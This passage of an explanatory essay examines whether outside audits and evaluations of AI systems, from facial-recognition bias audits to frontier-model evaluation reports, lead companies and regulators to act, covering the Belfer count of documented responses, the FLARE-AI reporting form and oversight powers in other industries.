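Microsoft, IBM and Face++ had all released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women, which had ranged from 20.8% to 34.7%, fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The two companies that nobody had named did much worse:

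| | Error rate, everyone | Error rate, darker-skinned women |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8.66% | 31.37% |
| Kairos | 6.60% | 22.50% |

For darker-skinned women, Amazon and Kairos were roughly where the other three had been in the first test. It looks as if being named made the difference, but to measure that effect you would need

effect of being named = change at the named companies − change at the others

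and the second term is missing, because the first audit did not include Amazon or Kairos. If Amazon's error rate for darker-skinned women had been 50% in 2017, it would have fallen by almost 19 points without any publicity, which is more than the smallest improvement among the named companies. Nobody chose at random which companies to name, either. Microsoft or IBM might already have been working on a better version when the audit came out, and five companies are too few to average out such differences.

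Publicity still seems the most likely explanation. All three named companies improved within months, and they improved a great deal for the group the audit highlighted, although that group also had the most room for improvement.

Amazon's response fits this explanation. After the 2019 follow-up named the company, it too released a new version. *Saving Face* (2020) tested the updated services on photographs of celebrities and found that Amazon classified gender correctly 99.75% of the time and Microsoft 99.94%. These figures can't be compared directly with the earlier ones because the photographs were different. Microsoft classified age, which the earlier audits had not tested, correctly 74.09% of the time and Amazon 58.40%, only slightly better than chance. The results are consistent with companies having fixed what the auditors had measured and little else, though age may simply be harder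 to guess.

The audit also seems to have influenced other testers. Raji and colleagues point out that before the audit, the US government's standards agency had not measured demographic differences in its regular tests of face recognition. For years, the agency had missed that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

### 179 findings and 25 documented responses

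Casper, Singh and two colleagues made a much broader count for general-purpose models in *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published on 18 November 2026. They reviewed 449 evaluation reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, and looked for public signs that anyone had acted on them.

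| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Adverse findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with no specific and proportionate company response on the public record | 154 (86.0%) |

That leaves 25 findings, or 14%, with an adequate documented response.

The result depends heavily on the coding rules. An adverse finding had to be an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer, and it had to describe something that might be a credible safety hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks. The second requirement makes it harder for a company to object that the researchers applied their own idea of danger. The researchers also set the criteria for significant risk beforehand.

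An adequate response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it to the testers. The researchers also had to consider it proportionate to the risk, which is partly a matter of judgement. If outside testers published a jailbreak, for example, a company would get no credit for thanking them and promising to investigate, for quickly blocking the jailbreak without telling anyone, or for announcing better filters without mentioning the testers.

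So the 86% is not the share of faults that companies left unrepaired. If they quietly fixed a share q of the 154, then

share unrepaired = 0.86 × (1 − q)

which comes to 43% if q is one half, and that assumes all 25 documented responses worked. Outsiders don't know q, but it is probably well above zero. A company may not want to describe a repaired safeguard in detail, because attackers would read the description too. It may have found the fault before the outsiders did and see no reason to credit them. It may also have replaced the model, which can remove a fault without anyone having aimed at it. And a company had less than three months to respond to a finding from the end of August 2026 before the study came out.

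The record may also look better than it should because a response can count as adequate without anyone checking that the mitigation works, so some of the 25 repairs may have failed. Several findings can also concern the same model, so one company's decision to answer or ignore a report could change the total by more than one. This makes 86% an unreliable guide to how a company will respond to the next finding.

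The study rightly concludes only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond to outsiders' findings in ways others can attribute and verify. This is a serious criticism even if q is high, because a hospital choosing a model can't take account of a repair it has no way of learning about.

Governments did little better than companies. The study found documented uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, about 19%, and only one of those cases involved binding action.

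By early December, no developer appears to have replied publicly to the Belfer study, and no detailed criticism of it seems to have appeared. The companies do say they value outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes this testing as a way to validate safety claims and "protect against blind spots". The simplest reply to the study would be for a company to publish a list of the findings about its models, with what it did about each one and when. If a fault is still dangerous to describe publicly, the company could give that entry to a regulator instead.

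### One report for every developer affected

Some jailbreaks work on models from many companies, so if only the first company to hear of one fixes it, other companies' users remain exposed. The person who finds the jailbreak has to work out whom else to tell. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, from developers, computer security groups and public databases. One of OpenAI's forms had seven fields, while a form from MITRE, a US research organisation, had 53. Eight of the systems coordinated with other organisations, but recipients didn't pass reports on by default. Only three accepted anonymous reports.

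Many of the AI researchers consulted didn't know what reporting channels existed, even at OpenAI and Anthropic. Some people post jailbreaks on social media instead, where attackers may see them before the developers do.

FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting form intended to connect these systems. The reporter answers a few questions about the kind of problem, and the form then shows only the 17 to 30 fields that apply, six of which are required. A useful report identifies the system, describes the flaw and its possible effects, and explains how to reproduce it.

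Identifying the system requires more than the model's name. Claude, for example, comes in several versions and modes, and people use it through Anthropic's website, its API or other companies' products. A developer needs these details to find the fault, but most existing forms ask only for the model's name or provide an open text box for the rest.

The reporter can download the finished report and handle it privately, or send it in one step to several developers, security coordinators and incident databases. A tester who found the same jailbreak in OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's chatbots would no longer have to fill in three forms. The report is in a standard, machine-readable format, so each recipient can sort it without asking the same questions again. All three companies helped to develop the system, as did CERT, which coordinates software vulnerability reports at Carnegie Mellon University.

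Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations and found that people who submit reports want a short form, while people who receive them want detail. Reporting can also carry legal risk, because child sexual abuse material can be illegal to possess whatever the motive. If a model produces such material, a tester who saves it as evidence and attaches it to a report could commit a crime and put the recipient at legal risk too. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave guidance on this.

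FLARE-AI can deliver a report but can't make anyone act on it. Sending a working attack to ten companies also raises the chance that it leaks before the slowest of them has a fix.

Public records can help developers learn from failures that nobody reported to them. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) classifies failures of AI agents by how they happened, so people who design tests can look for kinds of failure their own tests miss. It separates harm in real use from attacks that researchers only demonstrated. It doesn't rank companies, because public reports don't show how often agents ran without trouble, and a popular product would look worse simply because more people use it.

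### What inspectors in other industries can demand

The Belfer study also compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, though those bodies have quite different powers. It concludes that formal rules on access, response, repair and follow-up could make AI companies respond more consistently.

Under the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can order a company to recall dangerous food if the company won't do so voluntarily. A regulator can also leave a product on sale and warn people about it. In 2007, two outside researchers published an analysis of the heart risks of the diabetes drug Avandia, and the FDA put a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on the label. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) calculates that Avandia's share of prescriptions for its class of drugs in Medicaid, the US health programme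 for people on low incomes, fell from 56% to 19% in the Northeast and from 49% to 23% in the Midwest, while use of a rival drug rose. The analysis and the warning came out in the same year, so it's hard to say how much either would have achieved alone.

Transport regulators can stop a company from operating. After one of Cruise's driverless taxis dragged a pedestrian in 2023, California's motor vehicle department suspended the company's permits for driverless testing and for carrying the public. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators a false report, so inspectors also need a way to check a company's account of what went wrong.

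The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates crashes, can't order anyone to fix anything. But when it sends a safety recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, federal law requires the Secretary to reply in writing within 90 days, stating whether the department will adopt the recommendation and, if not, why.

In finance, Congress used publicity more deliberately. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit listed companies. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential for 12 months and publishes them only if the firm has not dealt with them by then.

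Most outside evaluators of AI are in a weaker position than the crash investigators because companies don't have to answer them. Requiring companies to reply within a fixed time would burden them little and wouldn't force them to accept a mistaken finding. It would also have removed much of the uncertainty in the Belfer count. The accounting rule could suit jailbreaks, which are dangerous to publish before they are fixed, but its 12-month period would be far too long for products that change every few weeks.

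Powers of recall are harder to apply to AI models. A developer that runs its model on its own computers can withdraw it in minutes, but one that has published the model's weights can't get back the copies people have downloaded.
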